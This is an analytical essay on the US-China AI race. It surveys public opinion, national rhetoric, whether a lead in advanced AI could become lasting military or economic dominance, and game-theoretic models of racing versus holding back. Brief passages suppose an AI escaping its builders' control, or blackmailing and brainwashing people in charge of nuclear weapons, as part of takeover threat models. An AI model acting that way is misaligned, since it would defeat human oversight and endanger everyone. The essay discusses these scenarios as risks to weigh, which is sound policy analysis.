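Americans who want to lead in AI do not necessarily want to race. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that urges the United States to compete with China in technology, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. About four in five said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80 percent also wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe.

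Surveys of experts have focused on danger and timing. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. A small chance of such a large loss can outweigh a likely economic gain, but AI Impacts did not ask whether being first would be worth the risk.

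In a spring 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries, 83 percent of respondents in China thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Online surveys in China overrepresent urban and educated people, and someone who likes AI products may have no opinion about AGI. Chinese specialists show some signs of concern. The research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any model in the past year.

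None of these surveys shows what Trump, Xi or their advisers believe in private. Their public statements are the best evidence available, but leaders also use such statements to bargain with each other and win support at home.

### How belief in the race reinforces itself

Each side uses the other's efforts to justify its own. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." It also quotes Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Beijing think tank, who said that China would never allow any country to dominate AI. "That is why China is so committed to push forward AI leadership," he said.

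*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes how this works. American chip restrictions lead China to become more self-reliant, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development. The essay calls this a technological security dilemma, in which each side speeds up because it assumes restraint would only let the other move ahead.

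A race can continue even after the rival has dropped out. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany had no serious bomb program, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. The project continued without the threat that had led many of them to join, as the American missile program did after satellites disproved the missile gap.

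The race also continues because it is close. Harris and Vickers found that rivals in a patent race try hardest when they are almost level. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said after the September summit that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models led by at least several months and wanted to extend the lead to 12 to 24 months, partly so that companies would have time to be careful. But a lead of a few months encourages the follower to keep trying and the leader to hurry, and efforts to widen it can alarm the follower long before they persuade it to give up.

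Companies benefit from the belief whether or not it is true. Paraná notes that OpenAI has called AI a race the United States "can and must win" while arguing for favorable policies and infrastructure. TechNet's *Advancing American AI Innovation* (2026), a letter to Trump from industry associations, begins with their commitment to American leadership in the "global artificial intelligence race". David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, used the same argument against state regulation, warning in Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) that 1,200 different laws could make America lose the race. The Korea Times' column observes that American companies often blame China for their speed, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another.

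The same argument can support opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips away from China, which would also hold back some of its competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has generally favored selling some of them to China so that developers there stay dependent on American technology. Each company's position fits its commercial interest, which is a reason to check its claims about China but not to dismiss them.

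### Reasons to fear losing

The rivalry would exist without the rhetoric. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies rather than coexistence. The AI+ targets do not establish this claim about intentions. There is better evidence of how the Chinese government already uses AI. Anthropic's paper cites censorship, the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang, and military purchases of Chinese models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In September 2026, American security agencies also accused Chinese companies of extracting huge amounts of data from American models to copy their abilities.

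Even if Beijing is not racing to AGI now, it could start. Aschenbrenner expects it to make an enormous effort once it recognizes what AGI would mean, and points out that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American officials who waited for proof of a Chinese crash program might learn of it too late. Sacks adds that Washington could not check whether China was keeping an agreement to slow down. During the Cold War the superpowers could count each other's missiles, but on AI, he said, "we don’t have trust and we can’t verify."

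A country can reasonably fear losing the race without wanting to win it. In the earlier stag hunt, a hunter had to be 75 percent confident that the other would cooperate before going after the stag. If a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −5 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 89 percent, even though neither hunter gains any more than before by abandoning the other. A government that expects a rival to dominate it if it loses is in the same position, and moderate trust will not be enough to make it hold back.

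Chinese leaders can reason the same way. The United States has restricted their access to chips, and its president has said America's destiny is to "dominate every industry". Before the summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state television said substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules applied equally to its own companies.

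## Would the first to build advanced AI gain lasting control?

People who think one side can win the AI race predict that the technology could turn a short lead in research into lasting power over everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early case for such a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Aschenbrenner makes much the same argument.

### From a small lead to a decisive one

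The argument has five steps, and each needs its own assumption.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research | AI can do the whole job, and there are enough chips to run its experiments |
| Research keeps speeding up | AI gets better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find |
| A small lead becomes a large one | Rivals can't copy the leader's work, steal it or stop it |
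| The large lead brings military dominance | The leader can turn ideas into working weapons that overcome a rival's nuclear forces |
| The dominance lasts | The AI obeys the leader, and no rival recovers |

Researchers call this speeding up an intelligence explosion. Suppose each big improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven. In theory, any number of improvements would then fit into four years, though physical limits would intervene. If each improvement instead needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and there is no explosion. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is an open question whether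 such gains would soon start to shrink.

An intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a long one. If two developers are three months apart and each makes one unit of progress a month, the leader is 3 units ahead. If the leader then automates its research and starts making ten units a month, it will be 30 units ahead by the time the follower does the same three months later. That lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old speed.

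The first to build advanced AI might not gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that progress may be gradual, so that AI at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They object that people who want to race often imagine a single level of capability that beats everything below it.

### Could AI overcome nuclear weapons?

To dominate the United States, China or Russia, the leader in AI would have to neutralize their nuclear weapons. Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that it could do this only by destroying a rival's weapons in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defense against them. He thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence.

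A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned. If the attack had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be 37 percent. With 99.999 percent reliability at each step, the chance would rise to 99 percent, but the attacker could not confirm that reliability beforehand because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

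Hacking might disable a rival's communications or its nuclear weapons. Fearon expects the damage would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. Nuclear forces already keep much of their equipment off outside networks, and a worried government could isolate it further.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a related argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). To find mobile weapons, an attacker has to combine readings from many kinds of sensors into one picture of where everything is. According to Fearon, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that this problem may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one, and that defenders can make it harder still with decoys. The argument relies partly on limits to computation and partly on missing information. The second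 part seems stronger, because AI might find a better algorithm but still couldn't recover information the sensors never picked up.

Defenders can also act at random. If a general chooses between several plans by flipping coins in private, no opponent, however intelligent, can predict the choice. A missile that changes course at random creates a similar problem for missile defense.

Fearon suggests that a country facing a very good missile defense could still threaten its rival without missiles, by smuggling small nuclear devices into the rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs, or by leaving them on the seabed or in orbit. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. If AI made it easy to find submarines at sea, the United States could keep some in Lake Superior and Russia some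 in Lake Baikal. Fearon accepts that these countermeasures could themselves be expensive and dangerous.

His main example of what nuclear weapons can do is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, about 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before the nuclear age, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined major power. Its nuclear forces now make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the United States has been unable to make North Korea give them up, despite having thousands more warheads. North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. But if an enormous advantage in wealth and arms gives the United States so little control over North Korea, faster economic growth from AI would not by itself let one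 nuclear power conquer another.

This protection covers only the nine countries with nuclear weapons, and perhaps the allies they are willing to defend. Fearon accepts that AI could help its first users defeat countries without nuclear weapons, or take less important territory from those that have them. Drones, for example, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The first country to build AGI could therefore gain a great deal of power over most of the world without gaining a decisive strategic advantage over its main rivals.

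### Methods nobody has thought of

Fearon responds to threats that people have already imagined. The best objection is that an AI far more capable than people might find methods nobody has considered, and a country cannot prepare a defense against a method it does not know about. A general in 1900 could have listed every known way to destroy a city and left out the atomic bomb. Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons, although he thinks large-scale mind control is fanciful.

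Recent events in cryptography give this answer some support. Fearon suggested protecting nuclear communications with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use today. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Days earlier, Anthropic had published a possible line of attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some of the main defenses against future quantum computers. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026) reports that British officials said the discoveries in the American warning were separate from Anthropic's.

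*AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes that anyone who says AI will do only the things on some list is starting from a bad premise. Still, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Even if it had, Fearon's printed tables of random codes would be safe if both sides used each code only once, because there would be no pattern for a computer to find.

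Fearon compares arguments that rest on AI's unknown powers to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no defense would be worth building. Racing would also make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy would be to destroy work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary.

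The possibility of unknown methods is a good reason not to assume that nuclear deterrence will last forever. It is a weaker reason to expect anyone to gain control, because a leader would have to risk losing several cities by relying on a method that nobody had fully tested. Fearon's argument is most convincing when the lead is only months and the rival has time to respond, and least convincing if the leader gets decades ahead before the rival notices.

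### How far ahead are the leaders?

A country could dominate the world economy without disarming anyone, but it would need to stay ahead for a long time. Suppose AI raises the leader's growth rate from 3 to 30 percent a year. If its rivals get equally good AI three months later, the leader's economy will have grown by about 6 percent relative to theirs. With a three-year lead, its economy will have doubled relative to theirs.

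The measured lead is much closer to three months than to three years. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI also found that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has averaged four months since January 2026.

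Other measurements are similar. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that an American model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

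These figures may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

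A short lag is also less reassuring if research is about to speed up. In the earlier example, the follower automated its research only three months after the leader, and the gap still grew tenfold. The measurements show that no country has so far turned a lead in AI into a lasting one, but they do not show whether research will speed up in this way.

### Copying, theft and cheap competitors

Followers keep up partly because it is easier to catch up than to push ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller improvements. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. In September, the NSA (2026) and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this. A leader could make distillation much harder by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then lose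 the income from selling access.

Keeping a model private also doesn't stop spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which a company at the top level could withstand a high-priority operation by a powerful state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think reaching level four would take much more than a few months. A single theft could erase years of advantage if the thief had the skill and chips to use the stolen model.

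Cheap rivals limit how much a leader can charge. In July 2026, a typical test task cost $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable, $0.95 on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $0.04 on DeepSeek's most capable system, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on one index and cost 60 percent as much. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

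Still, customers pay for the best models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a finding that closed-model companies took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, an AI marketplace, between May and September 2025. The article also notes that downloading a model is easier than running it. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. A country with far more chips than its rivals could run many more copies of the same model, so it might keep an economic advantage even after the others caught up in quality.

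Heavy private investment has not given the United States a large lead in model quality. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart in performance, although private investment in American AI had reached $285.9 billion.

### Slow adoption and the advantage of going second

Even the best AI brings little power until people put it to use. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant idea for drone swarms. Someone would have to build the factories, and an army would have to reorganize around the new weapons, which would take thousands of decisions by people who want different things. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They think a country probably could not quickly turn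 advances in AI into military dominance.

Latecomers can also learn from the leader's mistakes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, borrows Ding's idea that a sprint to build advanced AI will lead into a marathon to adopt it. Success in the marathon depends on the benefit left after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. Suppose advanced AI is worth 10 units a year to each of two countries. The first country loses 4 units a year to accidents, while the second starts two years later but is more careful and loses only 1. After using AI for four years, the second country will have matched the first's total gain, and it will pull ahead from then on.

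This calculation assumes that the first country doesn't use its two extra years to build still better AI. If an early lead compounds, the careful country may never catch up. People disagree about economic control mostly because they disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and whether the leader could keep its results to itself.

### Would the winner be better off?

Even if one country did get far ahead, it might not gain the benefits it expected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion could create a large lead but would also leave very little time to make each new system safe. An intelligence explosion would therefore make it more likely that everyone, including the leading country, loses control of AI.

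Even if the AI were obedient, other dangers would remain. A rival might start a war before the winner could use its advantage, or sabotage the data centers that the winner depends on. A small group inside the winning country might use the AI to seize power. People might also hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing the same, until they had little control left.

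For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma they use to represent the case for racing. They lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1 because joint racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because racing alone is less likely to bring dominance.

| Revised payoffs | B holds back | B races |
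|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, because if B holds back, A now gets 3 whether or not it races. But if B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs, racing is never worse for A and sometimes better, so A should race if it has any doubt that B will hold back.

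A slightly smaller prize would change this. If racing alone were worth 2.5, the game would be a stag hunt, and A would do better to hold back if it thought there was more than a two in three chance that B would too. The table also leaves out an effect that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for, which is that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a country can't treat its rival's choice as fixed. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

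### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes what AI can do from what leaders think it can do. Peace depends mainly on what leaders think. A mistaken belief can lead to a race, as belief in a missile gap did.

It can also lead to an attack. Mueller is most worried about preventive attacks, in which a state tries to stop a rival's AI program before it succeeds. The attacker might bomb data centers, hack them or assassinate researchers. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to stop working. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make a deterrent useless, but a state's leaders might still attack if they disagreed with him.

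A government could have reason to attack a rival's AI program without being very confident that the rival was about to get a decisive advantage. Suppose it thinks that domination by the rival would harm it five times as much as carrying out a successful attack. It would gain by attacking if it thought the chance of the rival getting that advantage was more than one in five. It could accept arguments like Fearon's, conclude that the danger was much smaller than AI companies suggest, and still put the chance above 20 percent. Mueller adds that the US government has limited influence over these beliefs, because companies and individuals have strong reasons to promote AGI to investors.

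Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, are more optimistic. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. If one gets ahead, they think it will be too unsure of the size and duration of its lead to attempt anything dramatic. But the same kind of uncertainty can frighten the follower, which has to guess how far behind it is.

Mueller doesn't think a preventive attack is inevitable. China's leaders might be content to let American companies build AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. But if they came to believe they were about to lose for good, they might feel the same desperation that led Japan's leaders to start a disastrous war in 1941.

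## How does the size of the prize change the choice to race or hold back?

Rivals have a reason to race when the prize is large and to hold back when they share a large danger. The simplest way to compare these incentives is a one-shot model, in which each side chooses only once. The prize is again the gap between coming first and coming second.

### Enmity, rivals and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

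A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The e stands for enmity, and it sets the size of the prize. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose capability varies evenly between 0 and μ, and none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, doubling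 either the enmity or the number of teams halves the safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If capability ranges from 0 to 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
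| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because teams can see when a race is close. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it with a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s to the second team, where e is the level of enmity, so the leader has to keep its own safety at or below Δ/e to make overtaking unattractive. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 limits the leader to a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows it to be completely safe.

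When enmity is low and cutting precautions greatly improves a team's position, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Later work also casts doubt on whether such information is generally dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes another model in which making capabilities public reduces the risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners.

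The model also caps enmity at 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could hate each other that much, but do not model this.

### When does it pay to race alone?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the choice with four numbers. Two countries each develop AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risks. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as loss of control.

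Suppose first that the rival keeps to the normal pace. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating is therefore better when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the prize, A − B, multiplied by how much accelerating raises the chance of winning it.

If the rival accelerates, both countries face the danger, c, whatever the first country does, so c does not affect which choice is better for it. Accelerating is then better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that amount is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

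With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table shows one country's expected payoff above and below this threshold.

| | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **c = 1** | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 |
| **c = 3** | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 6.6, compared with 6 if both hold back, so neither country can rely on the other to hold back. When c is 3, accelerating alone yields only 4.6, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to accelerate.

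The threshold also determines how much a country needs to trust its rival. By holding back, a country gains c − 1.6 if its rival also holds back and loses 1.6 if its rival accelerates. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is greater than 1.6/c, which is 53 percent when c is 3 and 10 percent when c is 16.

A larger prize raises the threshold in proportion. If A were 18 instead of 10, the threshold would be 3.2, and the case with c = 3 would become a prisoner's dilemma. Making second place better lowers the threshold. If B rose from 2 to 6, perhaps because the winner was sure to share the technology, the threshold would fall to 0.8. It would also fall if racing didn't help much, reaching 0.4 with x at 0.45.

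The claim that a country should always accelerate if its rival does assumes, as a simplification, that one accelerating country creates all of the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might be greater if both accelerate. If the second country's acceleration added more than 1.6 to the expected loss, that country would do better to hold back, even against an accelerating rival.

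### How likely does a disaster have to be?

Hunter Ash argued that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies that how high the probability must be depends on how bad the disaster would be.

If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which is negative. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, both get D, which is also negative. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. This is worse than the 0 from joint restraint once

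p > W/(W + |D|).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, p has to exceed 50 percent, as Ash said. If it is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so the essay concludes that cooperation should be possible by their own estimates.

The payoff from losing doesn't appear in this formula because a country that expects its rival to hold back can either hold back too or build alone, and it doesn't lose the race either way. However bad losing would be, it gives a country no reason to break an agreement that it is sure its rival will keep.

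But countries are rarely sure that a rival will hold back, and the worse it is to lose, the surer they need to be. Suppose W is 1, D is −9 and the risk is 20 percent, so the game is a stag hunt. If losing is worth −1, a country should hold back when it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will too. If losing is worth −5, that chance must be at least 71 percent. Ash's worry about being at a rival's mercy can therefore prevent an agreement, even though it doesn't turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

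If losing is worth only −0.5, two equal rivals gain on average by racing as long as the risk is below about 2.7 percent. Both then prefer a race to joint restraint, so neither wants an agreement and the game is a deadlock.

### Pausing even if the rival races

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one side can be ahead, and the danger depends on how many sides race. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both sides lose C if the winner loses control. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused has none. The pause is temporary, so a side that pauses can still win.

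Racing makes victory more likely, but luck also matters. The amount of luck depends on a number, σ, which Roussel and colleagues interpret as uncertainty about the technology. With σ = 0.1, a side that races alone against an equal rival wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.15/0.1)), or about 82 percent. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the expected payoffs are:

| One side's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
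|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.1226C |
| **Race** | 0.695 − 0.1226C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better once C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is better only once C is above about 8.9. There are therefore three possibilities:

- Both sides race if losing control costs less than 1.6 times the value of winning.
- Trust decides between 1.6 and 8.9, because each side wants to do what the other does.
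- Both sides pause above 8.9, whatever they expect of each other.

The threshold is higher because a second racer adds to the danger. When only the rival races, the chance of disaster is 12.3 percent, since the side that paused may still win safely. When both race, it is 15 percent. A side that pauses alone therefore lowers the chance of disaster by 2.7 percentage points, but it also lowers its own chance of a safe win from 42.5 percent to 18.2 percent. Pausing is worthwhile only if a disaster is at least about nine times as bad as winning is good.

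Within the middle range, the trust a side needs falls quickly as the danger grows. At C = 2, it has to think there is at least a 79 percent chance that its rival will pause, while at C = 5, a 20 percent chance is enough.

A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. If the loser gets 30 percent of what a safe winner gets (W = 0.7), trust matters once C is above about 0.8, and both sides pause once C is above about 5.9. Raising the loser's payoff to this level therefore halves the danger needed for a stable joint pause.

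Pausing is also easier when luck matters more. With W at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues connect this with doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. But one side always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how little a speed advantage affects the result.

In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on this model, the same researchers write that a moratorium makes sense once the expected payoff from racing turns negative. But in the model, a moratorium can make sense while that payoff is still positive. At C = 2, racing alone has an expected payoff of 0.45, while joint restraint is worth 0.5.

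### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

A lead changes the two sides' incentives in opposite ways. If one side is ahead by 0.2, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, it wins 88 percent of the time when both sides make the same choice. It still wins 62 percent of the time when it pauses and the other side races.

At C = 2, a leader facing a racing laggard gets 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, so it pauses. The laggard gets 0.21 by racing against a leader that pauses and 0.12 by pausing too, so it races. The same happens for any C between about 1.35 and 3.56. The leader already has a good chance of winning and doesn't want to ruin it with an accident. The laggard will probably lose anyway, so it has more reason to risk one.

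This is safer than a race between both sides, with a 5.7 percent chance of disaster instead of 15 percent. But a leader that uses its advantage to be careful cannot assume the laggard will do the same, even if both agree about the danger.

A smaller prize could persuade the laggard to stop. If a safe loss were worth half as much as a safe win, both sides would pause at C = 2. Jensen and colleagues describe a related result by Stafford and Trager, who found that a leader can have reason to share some of its technology in return for the laggard leaving the race, as long as the two are not too close.

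### What would holding back achieve?

Restraint means something different in each model. In the RAND game, both countries keep developing AI at a normal pace, and one of them still gets AGI. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody gets its benefits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause ends with one side building superintelligence safely. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer would find joint restraint much less attractive in the second model than in the third.

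All three also assume that restraint makes AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe a counterargument that slowing AI down could slow safety research too. Researchers may need more capable AI to learn how to control it, both because results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones and because better systems could do some of the research themselves.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, whether a pause would be used well matters about as much as how dangerous the AI is. Suppose a pause sets a side back just as far but lowers the winner's risk only from 15 to 10 percent. With equal rivals and W = 1, the harm from losing control would then have to be about 6 times the value of winning, instead of 1.6 times, for a joint pause to be stable.

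### Does a bigger prize bring a bigger danger?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prize and the danger, treated so far as separate numbers, are linked. People who argue for racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should be afraid of the race.

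The prospect of a decisive advantage gives rivals more reason to attack first. Gaining that advantage also probably requires AI to improve very fast, which leaves less time to make it safe. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. Even if it didn't escape, whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their own country as over others, so a democracy that won the race could stop being a democracy.

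A bigger prize encourages racing only if the danger grows more slowly than the prize. In the RAND game, if the shared cost of that danger is a fixed fraction of the prize, the size of the prize cancels out. Accelerating alone is then worthwhile only if the fraction is less than 0.5 − x, or 20 percent in the earlier example. A prize of 80 creates no more temptation to race than a prize of 8, because the shared cost is also ten times as large.

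Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They argue that an agreement could therefore work even if verification were far from perfect.

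In another, less encouraging example, a government thinks its own superintelligence would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it stops, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds. To make it stop, an agreement would have to give it more than 90 percent confidence that China won't build superintelligence. This government doesn't want to dominate anyone, but it is so afraid of being dominated that it needs very good verification.

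Some researchers still use the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, first models the United States and China as playing one. In this model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Sabotage is a different choice from development at full speed, though, because a country afraid to build superintelligence might still want to sabotage a rival that is building it.

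Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether the contest is an arms race, because moving fast may not benefit even the side that does it. People can race hard without a good reason, so the companies' behavior does not show which game they are in. A company that moves fast may be in a prisoner's dilemma, may be in a stag hunt with a rival it does not trust, or may have misjudged the danger.

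People disagree mostly about whether a side would rather race or hold back if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Those who expect AI to be controllable and the lead to be decisive tend to think it would race. If the lead is smaller, as Fearon's arguments about nuclear weapons suggest, or AI is harder to control, the side would rather hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a model that unfolds over time. In their model, the sides race when the hazard is low, and either racing or restraint is possible when it is intermediate.

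### Leaders and citizens

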